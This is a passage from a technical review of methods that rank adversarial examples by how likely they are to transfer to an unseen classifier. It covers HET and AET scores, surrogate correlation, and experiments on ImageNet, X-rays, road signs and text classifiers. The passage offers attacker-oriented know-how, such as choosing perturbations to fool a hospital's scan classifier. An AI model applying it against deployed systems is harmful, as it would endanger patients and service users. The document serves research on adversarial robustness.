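F may be infinite, so the attacker can't calculate S directly. They instead take n scoring surrogates from F and count how many the example fools. This gives the approximate expected transferability (AET):

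AET(x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ 1(fⱼ(x′) ≠ y)

AET works like an opinion poll in which each surrogate has one vote. Ideally the surrogates would be a random sample, but an attacker usually has to use models that are free to download or cheap to train. Levy and colleagues used three scoring surrogates, which never included the victim. In nearly all of their main tests, they gave the generating surrogate, the scoring surrogates and the victim different architectures to imitate an attacker who doesn't know the victim's design.

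### Replacing votes with confidence

With n surrogates, AET can take only n + 1 values, so many examples tie. Levy and colleagues describe an attacker with ten surrogates and 1,000 examples that fool all ten. All 1,000 score 1.0, although some would fool a larger share of F than others. If the attacker needs only 100, they have to pick at random. More surrogates would break some of the ties, but training a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet can take four days on common hardware.

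Heuristical expected transferability (HET) gets more information from the same surrogates by replacing each vote with a confidence:

HET(x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − σ_y(fⱼ(x′)))

where σ_y(fⱼ(x′)) is the confidence of surrogate j in the true label. For a targeted attack, the attacker could average the surrogates' confidence in the chosen label instead, but Levy and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

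The table below shows an invented case with two labels, so an adversarial example fools a surrogate when the surrogate's confidence in the true label falls below 0.5. The middle columns show this confidence for each surrogate.

| Example | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | AET | HET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3/3 | 0.70 |
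| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3/3 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3/3 | 0.66 |

The HET of A, for instance, is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.75.

AET ranks B, C and D equally and A last. HET ranks them C, A, B, D. Putting C first makes sense, since all three surrogates assign the wrong label a probability near 1. But HET also ranks A above B and D, even though A failed to fool the third surrogate and B and D fooled all three.

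Three numbers aren't enough to tell whether this is a mistake. If the third surrogate is unusual, A could be a better choice than B, because the other two surrogates are so confidently wrong about A that a similar victim would probably be wrong too. But if a third of the models in F resemble the third surrogate, A will fail on about a third of victims, while B may fail on none. An attacker could also rank by votes and use HET only to break ties, which gives C, B, D, A, but Levy and colleagues didn't test this combination.

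To measure how good a ranking is, they use transferability at k, the share of the k highest-ranked examples that fool the victim v:

T_k = (1/k) Σ 1(v(x′) ≠ y), summed over the k highest-ranked examples

Suppose B, C and D fool the victim and A doesn't. The HET order then gives T₁ = 1, T₂ = 1/2, T₃ = 2/3 and T₄ = 3/4, while ranking by votes first gives 1, 1, 1 and 3/4. If only D fails instead, HET gives 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, and ranking by votes first gives 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4.

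When k includes every example, the order doesn't matter and T_k equals the unranked transfer rate. The number of examples that transfer also limits T_k. If 200 of 1,000 transfer, even a perfect ranking gives a T₅₀₀ of only 40%.

### HET against AET

Levy and colleagues compared the two scores on ImageNet. They used PGD with a budget of 1/255 to make examples on a ResNet-50 and ranked them with three scoring surrogates. Only about 20% of the unranked examples fooled the victim, another ResNet-50. Ranking by HET gave a higher success rate than ranking by AET, especially when k was small.

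Ties probably explain why the difference was largest there. With three surrogates, AET has only four possible values. *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Elovici and Mirsky, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, used 37,729 ImageNet images. If a tenth of the resulting examples fooled all three surrogates, about 3,800 would tie for first place, and the top 100 by AET would be a random selection from them.

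The setup of the comparison also favored confidence scores. The ImageNet models in the earlier version differed only in their random initial weights, so the surrogates and the victim were about as similar as separately trained models can be. An exact confidence on one model is probably a good guide to the others. HET may have less of an advantage over AET on a different kind of victim. Levy and colleagues' tests across architectures don't show whether it does, because they compare HET with single-surrogate scores rather than with AET.

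### More than two labels, and small changes to the input

With more than two labels, HET can rank an example that doesn't fool the surrogate above one that does, even when there is only one surrogate. Suppose the surrogate gives an example's true label a probability of 40% and two other labels 30% each. The surrogate classifies this example correctly, and the example scores 0.60. If the surrogate gives another example's true label 45% and a wrong label 50%, it misclassifies that example, but the score is only 0.55.

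A score that includes the strongest wrong label avoids the problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use one to attack text classifiers:

δ(x′) = Σⱼ wⱼ (σ_y(fⱼ(x′)) − max σ_c(fⱼ(x′))), where the maximum is over all labels c other than y

The term in brackets is negative when the example fools surrogate j, so lower totals are better. In the case above, the total is 0.10 for the first example and −0.05 for the second, so the second correctly ranks higher. With two labels and equal weights wⱼ, this score gives the same ranking as HET.

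The method weights the surrogates in several ways because the attacker doesn't know which are most like the victim. Each set of weights produces its own candidates. The attacker then ranks the finished candidates by their average score over slightly altered versions of each text. The altered versions help because a candidate may fool the surrogates only with its exact wording, which happens to fall in a narrow region where their confidence is low, and the victim may have no such region.

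However, the same surrogates make and rank these candidates, so low confidence is less informative than in Levy and colleagues' method. Liu, Xu and colleagues also count an attack as successful if any one of the selected candidates works, which is easier to achieve than a high transferability at k. If one candidate in ten works, the attack is a full success by their measure, but T₁₀ is 10%.

Levy and colleagues' 2022 version also scores altered copies, but because a victim may resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it. The attacker applies random changes of this kind before running the image through the scoring surrogates. Expected transferability then accounts for unknown processing as well as an unknown model.

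### Sampling error and correlated surrogates

Like any poll, AET has a sampling error. If the surrogates are independent random draws from F, its standard error is

√(S(1 − S) / n)

For an example that fools 90% of the models in F, the standard error of the estimated fooling rate is 0.17 with three surrogates and 0.095 with ten. The ensemble could therefore easily rank two examples with true rates of 0.9 and 0.8 in the wrong order.

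Surrogates are rarely independent. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the standard error becomes

√(S(1 − S) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

This equals the error from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent surrogates. The table shows the effect for S = 0.9.

| Surrogates | Standard error, ρ = 0 | Standard error, ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent number of independent surrogates, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
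| 10 | 0.095 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.98 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten surrogates are worth fewer than two independent ones, and no number of surrogates is worth more than two.

Correlation arises when surrogates share something that the rest of F lacks. Suppose half the models in F are convolutional networks and half are vision transformers, and an example fools all the convolutional networks but none of the transformers. Its expected transferability is 0.5. An attacker who downloads ten convolutional networks as surrogates will get an AET of 1.0, and adding ten more convolutional networks won't correct the error.

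Differences in architecture may not be enough to prevent this. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attacks on models that detect manipulated images. Transfer depended most on whether two detectors had exactly the same backbone (a detector's main network) for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other. An attacker who chooses scoring surrogates with different architectures but the same training data may therefore get varied votes for one attack and nearly identical votes for another.

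Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend measuring the similarity between models directly with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1. They advise defenders to test a model with some surrogates that resemble it and some that don't. Attackers can't compute CKA with the victim because that requires access to the victim's internal activations, but they can compute it between their own surrogates and discard near-duplicates.

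Varied surrogates are useful mainly to an attacker who knows little about the victim. If the attacker knows that the victim is a ResNet trained on ImageNet, F contains only such models, and adding a transformer to the scoring set would make it less representative of F. In that case, the attacker wants surrogates that agree because they all resemble the victim.

HET often has a smaller sampling error than AET, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a given mean varies most when it can only be 0 or 1, as votes are. Suppose 1 − σ_y averages 0.9 over F with a standard deviation of 0.1. With three independent surrogates, the standard error of HET is then 0.06, compared with 0.17 for AET at S = 0.9. This may be another reason that HET did better in the ResNet-50 test. But HET estimates the average lack of confidence across F, not the share of F that the example fools.

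### What the theory of ensembles adds

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed a theory of attacks that use several models to make an example. They too treat models as draws from a population. Let L(x′) be an example's average loss over that population, and let x* be the example within the perturbation budget for which this average is highest. They define the transferability error of x′ as

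TE(x′) = L(x*) − L(x′)

For a squared loss, they split this into

TE(x′) = L(x*) − (f̄(x′) − y)² − Var(f(x′))

where f̄(x′) is the average output of the models and Var is the variance of their outputs. They call the second term vulnerability and the third diversity. Both reduce the error, so the best examples make models wrong on average and also make them disagree.

The theory concerns average loss, which can be high even if an example fools fewer models, so it does not follow that an attacker should prefer examples on which the scoring surrogates disagree. In the worked example, take the confidence in the true label as the output and 1 as the correct value. The average squared loss is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 for A and 0.490 + 0.002 = 0.49 for B. The second term in each sum is the disagreement, which widens A's lead over B even though A's disagreement comes from the surrogate it failed to fool.

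Variance also mattered little in Yao and colleagues' experiments. They trained 54 small networks by combining six architectures, three ways of altering the training images and three strengths of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They attacked a ResNet-18 using up to 18 of these networks at a time, and adding models consistently raised the success rate. But variance was about a tenth of the loss when they varied the number of attack steps, and about a hundredth of vulnerability on CIFAR-10 when they varied the number of models.

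They also proved an upper limit on the transferability error. If the loss is never above β, then with probability at least 1 − q

TE ≤ 4R + β √( (18γ/N) · ln( 2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/a) / q ) )

N is the number of surrogates, and R measures their complexity. H measures how strongly their parameters depend on one another, and is 1 if they are independent. The constant a can be any number above 1, and γ = a/(a − 1). More surrogates and less dependence both lower the limit. Yao and colleagues point out that surrogates trained for similar tasks can't be assumed independent, so they needed a proof that allows for dependence.

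The formula supports using many different surrogates, but it is too loose to determine how many. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1, but with q = 0.05 the second term alone exceeds 1 when there are fewer than 92 surrogates, even if they are independent.

Scoring is an easier problem than the one this theory addresses. An attack searches for an input that does well on its particular surrogates, so the proof has to allow for the worst input the search might find. In Levy and colleagues' method, the examples are finished before the surrogates score them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, therefore applies if the surrogates are independent draws from F. With at least 185 surrogates, it guarantees with 95% probability that the HET of one example is within 0.1 of its average over F. The same guarantee for 1,000 examples at once requires at least 530. Three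 surrogates are far too few for any such guarantee, so experiments have to show that they are useful.

### Why the score is not a probability

A score is calibrated if events scored at 70% happen 70% of the time. HET ranks adversarial examples, but its definition doesn't guarantee that its scores are calibrated. In the worked example, A scores higher than B (0.75 against 0.70), even though A fooled two of the three surrogates and B fooled all three.

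Better-calibrated surrogates wouldn't solve this. A calibrated classifier is correct on about 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Calibration therefore concerns one model's accuracy across many images, whereas expected transferability is the fraction of models that a single example fools. A classifier calibrated on ordinary photographs may also be badly calibrated on adversarial ones.

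The HET order depends on how confident the surrogates tend to be, so two sets of surrogates that always predict the same labels can produce different rankings. For example, squaring the odds that each surrogate assigns to the true label raises confidences above 0.5 and lowers those below 0.5, but changes no predicted label. The HET of B rises from 0.70 to 0.84 and that of A only from 0.75 to 0.76, so B overtakes A. If the confidences become more extreme still, HET approaches AET.

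Picking the highest score from many candidates adds another error. Suppose 1,000 examples each fool exactly half of F, and the attacker scores them with three independent surrogates. About 125 examples will fool all three by chance and get an AET of 1.0, but each still has only a 50% chance of fooling the victim.

Levy and colleagues don't check whether their scores match actual success rates. Transferability at k doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the examples. Cox and Bunzel propose using regression to estimate the risk of transfer, but they report no experiment comparing the estimates with outcomes.

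An attacker could try to calibrate HET without querying the victim. They would treat each scoring surrogate in turn as the victim, compute HET from the others, and record whether each example works. They could then fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·HET))

with a and b chosen to match the results. The worked example provides 12 such trials, of which 11 succeed. The one failure is A on the third surrogate, where the other two give it a HET of 0.93, higher than in any of the successful trials except those of C. Thousands of examples would give a smoother curve, but with three surrogates it would still rest on only three stand-in victims, and its probabilities would apply only to victims that resemble them.

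## How much did ensemble ranking improve success in its tests?

Three scoring surrogates are too few to guarantee anything about an unseen victim, so the case for HET depends on how well it has worked in experiments. In the main experiments, by Levy and colleagues, 33% of all ImageNet examples fooled the victim on average, compared with 98% of those HET ranked in the top 5%. The gains were less reliable on some other datasets, and much smaller for an attacker who had to use one particular image.

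### How the tests worked

Levy and colleagues used four image collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, about 30,000 chest X-rays in three classes, and about 3,000 pictures of road signs in 58 classes. They attacked five kinds of network: three convolutional (DenseNet, EfficientNet and ResNet) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). Each kind served both as the surrogate used to generate adversarial examples and as the victim, which gave 25 pairs for each collection.

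The test for each pair had four steps:

1. They removed every image that was misclassified before any attack, so that ordinary errors wouldn't count as transfer. A real attacker can't do this for an unseen victim, but such images would only help.
2. They made an untargeted adversarial example from each remaining image on the generating surrogate. The budget was 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other collections.
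3. They ranked the examples by HET, using three scoring surrogates.
4. They counted how many of the top 5%, 10% and 20% fooled the victim.

They compared the results with the unranked transfer rate and with an upper bound, which they got by testing every example on the victim and putting the successful ones first. No black-box attacker could do this, but it gives the best result any ranking of those examples could achieve.

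### Choosing among images

These are the average results for PGD over the 25 pairs, calculated from Levy and colleagues' figures. "Best possible" is the upper bound.

| Collection | Unranked | Top 5% by HET | Best possible top 5% | Top 20% by HET | Best possible top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33% | 98% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 95% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 84% | 100% | 65% | 90% |
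| Road signs | 13% | 59% | 74% | 35% | 45% |

ImageNet gave the best results, and they varied little between pairs. Without ranking, transfer success ranged from 20% to 60%, but success in the top 5% was at least 93% for every pair and 100% for one. In the top 20%, it ranged from 75% to 98%.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose the owner notices half of all failed attempts and attempts are independent. By the formula given earlier, an attacker with a 33% chance of success per attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding before being detected. With a 98% chance per attempt, this rises to 99%.

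An attacker who would lose 19 times as much from failure as they would gain from success needs a 95% success rate to break even. The top 5% reached that rate in 22 of the 25 pairs on ImageNet, 12 on chest X-rays and five on CIFAR-10. Levy and colleagues describe the results on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as close to the upper bound. That is fair for the top 5% on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the top 5% would still fail about one time in six.

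The chest X-ray average includes some easy cases. In four of the five pairs where the generating surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, between 85% and 99% of examples transferred without ranking. Leaving out all five same-architecture pairs lowers the unranked success rate to 32%, but the top-ranked 5% of examples still succeed 94% of the time.

The choice of attack made little difference on ImageNet. The top 20% of examples succeeded 88% of the time for both PGD and PGD with momentum, and 91% of the time for FGSM. Levy and colleagues suggest that FGSM transfers well because its single large step doesn't exploit minor features that only the surrogate has. However, they report the unranked success rate only for PGD. FGSM may have produced more examples that transferred, so its higher score doesn't show that HET ranks FGSM examples better.

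### Ranking can't create examples that transfer

The unranked transfer rate limits what any ranking can do. If a share r of all examples fool the victim and the attacker uses the top share q, the success rate can't exceed

r / q, or 100% if that is lower

Using the top 5% can therefore raise the success rate to at most 20 times the unranked rate, which is still low when very few examples transfer.

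For one of the road-sign pairs, Levy and colleagues made examples on an EfficientNet and tested them on a ViT. Their published percentages imply that there were about 310 examples, of which three fooled the ViT. The top 5% contained 15 examples, so even with a perfect ranking, an attacker who picked one of them at random would succeed only 20% of the time. HET achieved that rate, which means it put all three successful examples in the top 15.

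Levy and colleagues say that road signs are hard to rank because the collection is small, which may leave the surrogates poorly matched to the victim, and because resizing the images may distort their features. These problems probably explain part of the gap between the 59% success rate of HET's top 5% and the maximum possible rate of 74%. Even perfect ranking could not have reached 100%, because too few examples transferred.

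Ranking also adds little when nearly every example transfers. In Levy and colleagues' 2022 version, 92% of PGD examples made on one ResNet-18 fooled other ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, so no ranking could add more than eight percentage points. Ranking helped more with FGSM, raising the success rate from 56% without ranking to 96% for the 40% of examples that HET ranked highest.

The perturbation budget therefore affects how useful ranking is. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) reports that many models had a 100% transfer rate for PGD at a budget of 8/255, twice the largest budget in Levy and colleagues' tests. An attacker who can use that budget against such a model does not need ranking. Ranking helps most when the attacker must keep the perturbation small, or when the victim model is hard to fool but not so hard that almost no examples transfer.

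### When the image is fixed

Someone who has to tamper with one patient's scan can only choose among perturbations of it.

Let p be the share of perturbations of one image that fool the victim. An attacker who makes m perturbations at random and picks one blindly succeeds with probability p. With a perfect ranking, they succeed if at least one of the m perturbations works, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

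With five perturbations, a perfect ranking raises the chance of success from 50% to 97% if p is 0.5, and from 10% to 41% if p is 0.1. It makes no difference if p is 0 or 1. Choosing among perturbations therefore helps only when some perturbations of an image work and others don't. Katzir and Elovici found that perturbations of the same image tend to have similar chances of transferring, so many images don't have this mix.

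In 2022, Levy and colleagues tested this by making five perturbations of each CIFAR-10 test image with PGD, choosing one by HET and trying it on the victim. All the models were ResNet-18s. In some tests, the victim compressed each image as a JPEG or changed its resolution before classifying it.

| How the perturbation was chosen | Unprocessed | JPEG compression | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 81% | 35% | 36% |
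| By HET | 89% | 36% | 37% |
| By HET on processed copies | not applicable | 52% | 44% |
| Best possible | 95% | 63% | 52% |

On unprocessed images, HET raised the success rate by eight percentage points, a little over half of the possible gain. For about 5% of images, none of the five perturbations worked. If each perturbation had the same 81% chance of working on every image, all five would fail for only about one image in 4,000. The failures were therefore concentrated in a small group of images that were hard to attack with any perturbation.

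Compression and resizing removed almost all of HET's advantage. The advantage recovered when the attacker applied the same kind of processing to the examples before scoring them, but this requires some knowledge of the victim's preprocessing. Even then, no perturbation worked for 37% of images under JPEG compression.

### Why the later perturbation results look better

The later version of the work includes a larger test of perturbation ranking, with all five architectures and all four collections. Levy and colleagues took 100 images from each collection and used PGD to make 25 or 27 perturbations of each (their method description says 27, but their results say 25). They then chose the perturbation of each image that ranked highest by HET.

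When they held the image fixed in this way, they found that ranking improved transfer "modestly in many situations" but was less effective than choosing among images. Ranking helped most when the surrogate used to generate the example had the same architecture as the victim. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim could match its architecture only by luck.

Levy and colleagues also report much higher success rates for the same experiment, often 100%, but only for selected examples. After choosing the best perturbation of each image, they ranked the 100 resulting examples and reported the success of the top 5%, 10% and 20%. Those figures don't apply to someone with one fixed image, who can't choose among images.

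The second round probably accounts for most of the gain. The averages below compare it with the earlier test, which involved choosing among images without first choosing among perturbations.

| Collection | Top 5%, images only | Top 5%, perturbations then images | Top 20%, images only | Top 20%, perturbations then images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98% | 98% | 88% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 95% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
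| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 83% | 65% | 67% |

Choosing the best perturbation first did not visibly improve success, even though the unranked rates in the two tests were similar. The comparison is rough because the second test used only 100 images per collection. Still, it does not support Levy and colleagues' statement that these tables show HET consistently finding the most transferable perturbation of a given image.

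The perturbations also differed in strength because Levy and colleagues varied the step size between 0.1/255 and 0.3/255 and the number of steps between 10 and 20. At the lowest settings, PGD can move a pixel at most 1/255 from its random starting point, which on ImageNet could be anywhere within a budget of 4/255. At the highest, it can move the pixel up to 6/255. Some of the benefit of ranking may therefore have come from discarding attacks that stopped too early, which an attacker could avoid by running every attack for longer.

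For an attacker with a single scan, the best available estimate is that ranking raises the success rate by several percentage points, and by less if the hospital's software processes images in an unknown way. HET might be more useful for deciding whether to attack at all. If every perturbation of the scan scores badly, the image is probably hard to attack.

### How reliable the figures are

The preprint of Levy and colleagues' article, which *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* published in October 2024, seems to contain labelling errors in its CIFAR-10 results. For PGD examples made on a ViT, the unranked transfer rates in the main table are 77% to another ViT and 8% to a DenseNet, but in the perturbation test's table they are 6% and 71%. In the main table, the top 20% of momentum examples also fool the ViT only 34% of the time, less than half the unranked rate for PGD.

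The most likely explanation is that different columns list the victims in different orders. The labels are probably correct for the PGD columns, because victims with the same architecture as the generating surrogate usually have the highest transfer rates there, which agrees with the text. The averages above don't depend on row order, but a CIFAR-10 figure for a single pair may belong to a different victim.

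Some of the samples are also very small. In the perturbation tables, the top 5% is five images, so one more success changes a result by 20 percentage points. For road signs, the top 5% seems to have contained two to 20 images for PGD. For FGSM examples made on a ViT, it apparently contained one image, since the success rate was 0% for three victim models and 100% for the other two.

This matters most for the claim that ranking nearly guarantees success for an attacker who sends only the top-ranked example. Each collection provides just 25 tests, one for each pair. Even if all 25 were independent and succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. The ImageNet result for the top 5% covers far more images, so it is stronger evidence that the highest-ranked examples usually work. However, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks come with no guarantee.

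The experiments also used few victims, and these had a lot in common with the surrogates. Levy and colleagues describe using a single training set per collection for both victims and surrogates. For the X-ray and road-sign collections, they fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet photographs, so these models also shared their early training. An attacker whose surrogates learned from different data might get a worse ranking. When the victim was a ViT, one of the scoring surrogates was a ViT of a different size, because training another kind of network would have taken too long. The results for those victims therefore don't show how well ranking works for an attacker without a ViT surrogate.

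Levy and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and didn't include victims trained to resist adversarial examples, so their results are probably better than they would be in harder cases. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in 2016 that targeted examples transfer much less often, and hardened victims should also lower the transfer rate. A low rate reduces the best possible result, as it did for road signs. These experiments don't show whether HET would still rank examples well in those harder cases.

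### Later methods

No independent group appears to have repeated these tests, but researchers have developed related methods. The closest is *PEAS* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024), by a team that includes Mirsky, who also worked on HET. *PEAS* is designed for an attacker with one image. It makes several subtly altered copies of the image, tests adversarial perturbations of these copies on a set of surrogates, and uses the example most likely to transfer.

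This should help with images for which every ordinary perturbation fails. If a slight alteration moves the image closer to the victim's decision boundary, the attacker has a better starting point. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Avraham and Mirsky report an average success rate 2.5 times that of existing ranking methods. A success rate above 40% can't rise 2.5-fold, so the largest relative gains must have come where the earlier methods usually failed. The comparison also rests on the assumption that the initial alteration is harmless. The finished image contains both the alteration and the perturbation, so the total change may exceed ε even if the perturbation alone doesn't.

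*SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues' method for text, also ranks its finished examples. To make them, it replaces words with synonyms until the text has changed by more than the budget allows. It then restores original words one at a time until the text is within the budget, each time choosing the word whose return leaves the surrogates least confident in the true label. Changing too many words at first makes the method less dependent on correctly identifying the important ones from the start.

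Liu and colleagues report much higher success rates than rival methods on four text datasets. They also tested the attack on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud services. Their method differs from rival attacks in how it generates examples as well as in ranking them, so comparing it with them can't show how much the ranking contributed.

An attacker with many surrogates could also use most of them to make better examples. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that uses a different selection of models at each step. Using four models at a time from a pool of 20, the attack achieved 8.5% higher transfer than existing attacks with the same amount of computation.

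Better examples transfer more often without ranking, which also raises the best result that ranking can achieve. But the models used for scoring must be separate from those used to make the examples, so an attacker with 20 models must divide them between the two tasks. Using more models to make the examples is probably better when very few transfer, as with most of the road-sign pairs. If a third already transfer, as on ImageNet, keeping three models for scoring can be enough to find examples that nearly always work.

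## Can transfer to one particular victim ever be predicted with certainty?

Ranking improved the attacker's odds in most of those tests, but the attacker still couldn't be sure that a chosen example would work. Katzir and Elovici go further, arguing that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given example will fool a given victim without knowing the victim's parameters, and that transfer is therefore not much of a threat to real systems. Later papers still cite this conclusion, including *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025). Yet Elovici also co-wrote both versions of the ranking work by Levy and colleagues.

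### The argument

Katzir and Elovici's reasoning has four steps:

1. An example transfers if one of the victim's decision boundaries runs between the original image and the altered one.
2. The training data, the learning algorithm and the random initial weights determine where those boundaries run.
3. A black-box attacker may know the data and the algorithm, but not the initial weights.
4. The attacker therefore can't predict whether a given example will transfer.

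The claim that transfer depends on boundaries is true almost by definition, since a boundary is where the label changes. Other researchers had doubted that similar boundaries could explain transfer, partly because transfer rates can change when the surrogate and the victim swap roles, whereas similarity is the same in both directions. Katzir and Elovici avoid this objection by considering one example at a time. But their claim holds for every classifier, including very simple ones, so it doesn't make transfer harder to predict. The attacker also only needs to know which side of the boundary one point lies on, not where the whole boundary is.

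Their account of how boundaries form is more informative. The learning algorithm sets the general shape of the boundaries. For example, a linear classifier divides inputs with a flat surface, and a decision tree divides them into boxes. The training images fix the correct label at certain points, and training often pushes boundaries away from those points. But images have so many pixels that large regions of the input space contain no training images. Training has little effect there, so the boundaries depend mostly on the network's initial weights.

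This account supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. An attacker who knows the data and the algorithm knows two of the three things that shape the boundary. Without the weights, the attacker can't be certain, but could still predict transfer well if the boundaries near adversarial examples depend mainly on the data. Only experiments can show how much those boundaries depend on chance.

### How much the initial weights matter

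Two networks can have the same design and accuracy and still disagree about particular images. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work in which random initial weights affected performance more than the random order of the training data did. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes running the same attack on several networks that differed only in their initial weights. The networks had different weak spots, and the adversarial examples lay scattered around the original image.

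But these weak spots aren't entirely random. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) compared the adversarial directions of two networks with independent initial weights and found that they began to align after the first few training steps, before either network had become more accurate. Mądry and colleagues also found some correlation between the gradients of differently initialised networks on the same image. The resemblance seems to be stronger at the decision boundary, where *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports that gradients are more similar between models than gradients computed in the usual way.

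*TREND* (2020) compares ten networks with different initial weights for each of three designs. The number of examples that transferred hardly varied, and the paper concludes that initialisation doesn't have a significant effect. However, the same number of successes can come from different examples, and an attacker needs to know which ones work.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) is more useful here because it compares the same images across networks. It measured the length of the adversarial perturbation for MNIST images on networks trained with five different random seeds. The length varied less between networks for one image than between images for one network. An image that is easy to attack on one network is therefore probably easy to attack on another.

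### A hundred victims with different initial weights

Katzir and Elovici first considered an attacker who knows everything about the victim except its weights. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate and 100 more as victims. All had the same design, training algorithm and training images, and differed only in their initial weights. They then used the surrogate to make 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images, and measured the share of the 100 victims that each example fooled. This share estimates the example's expected transferability, S, when F contains every network that the same training could produce.

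They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 101 copies of VGG-19, a deeper convolutional network, and 100 images, again with 100 examples from each.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of victims fooled, untargeted | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Average share of victims fooled, targeted | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation across all examples | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Average standard deviation among examples from one image | 0.02 | 0.19 |

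On MNIST, very few images had an average untargeted share of 0.8 or more, and none had a targeted share above 0.6. Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is hard to predict because it is rare and "local", meaning that it depends heavily on the original image.

If transfer depends on the image, the image helps to predict it. Differences between images account for at least 69% of the variance (the squared standard deviation) on MNIST and at least 53% on CIFAR-10. These are lower limits because the published averages don't give an exact split. A share between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, which limits how much of the variance can come from within images.

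An attacker could find out which examples transfer well without touching the victim, because the 100 victims are interchangeable. Any one of them could be the real victim and the rest could be scoring surrogates. Suppose the attacker tests an example on only one scoring surrogate. Let μ be the average share of victims fooled and s the standard deviation across all examples. The probability that a random example fools both the surrogate and the victim is the average of S², which is μ² + s². If the example fools the surrogate, the probability that it also fools the victim is therefore

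(μ² + s²) / μ

Katzir and Elovici don't make this calculation, but their figures imply that an example that fools the surrogate has about a 48% chance of fooling the victim on MNIST, compared with 8% for an example picked at random. On CIFAR-10, the chance is 92%, compared with 36%. If the example fails on the surrogate, the chance is only about 4% on either dataset. Even one scoring surrogate is therefore quite informative when the attacker knows the victim's design and training data.

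The same figures show how much depends on the victim's own luck. The variance of a single success or failure has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = s² + average of S(1 − S)

The attacker can remove the first part by learning each example's S. The second part comes from the victim's initial weights, so it remains even if the attacker knows S exactly. It makes up about 56% of the variance on MNIST but only 12% on CIFAR-10.

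*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) proposes a related measure of luck, the probability that two training repeats give the same input different labels. If the two outcomes are success and failure, this probability is 2S(1 − S), which averages about 8% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. Two repeats therefore agree on about 92% of MNIST examples, but always predicting failure would be right just as often. The surrogate is valuable on MNIST because it identifies the few examples that have a good chance of working.

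### Is the CIFAR-10 figure plausible?

The CIFAR-10 calculations rely on the standard deviation of 0.45, which is surprisingly high. Shares with an average of 0.36 can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48, which they reach only if every example fools either all the victims or none. At 0.45, some examples must fool at least 92% of the victims. If no share exceeded M, the variance could be at most 0.36 × (M − 0.36), which reaches 0.45² only if M is at least 0.92.

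Yet Katzir and Elovici write that perfect transfer was extremely rare. Both statements can be true if "perfect" means fooling all 100 victims. An example that fools 95 of them would not count as perfect, but it would be good enough for most attackers.

The paper defines the figure as the standard deviation of the examples' shares, and it doesn't seem to measure anything else. It can't refer to targeted attacks, because an average of 0.23 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.42. It can't refer to individual successes and failures either, because their standard deviation would be 0.48. The figure could still be a mistake, so the MNIST results are safer evidence.

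Katzir and Elovici also found that targeted examples made from the same CIFAR-10 image could fool widely differing shares of the victims. They infer that different perturbations of an image fool different sets of victims, which would make prediction harder still. But the shares show only how many victims each perturbation fools, not which ones. If one perturbation fools 90 victims and another fools 40, the 40 may all be among the 90, in which case the attacker should use the first perturbation.

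### Changing the generating surrogate

In the third experiment, Katzir and Elovici tested whether the surrogate's initial weights matter by training two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in those weights. They attacked the same 100 images on both, with identical settings, and compared each example with its counterpart from the other surrogate. The outcomes matched 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. After they removed the examples that had fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. They conclude that an attacker can't predict transfer with surrogates in a laboratory.

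Removing shared failures makes the agreement look worse than it is, because correctly predicting a failure is useful too. If the removed cases are exactly those in which both counterparts failed, the untargeted percentages imply this breakdown:

| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both examples failed | 73% |
| Only one succeeded | 20% |
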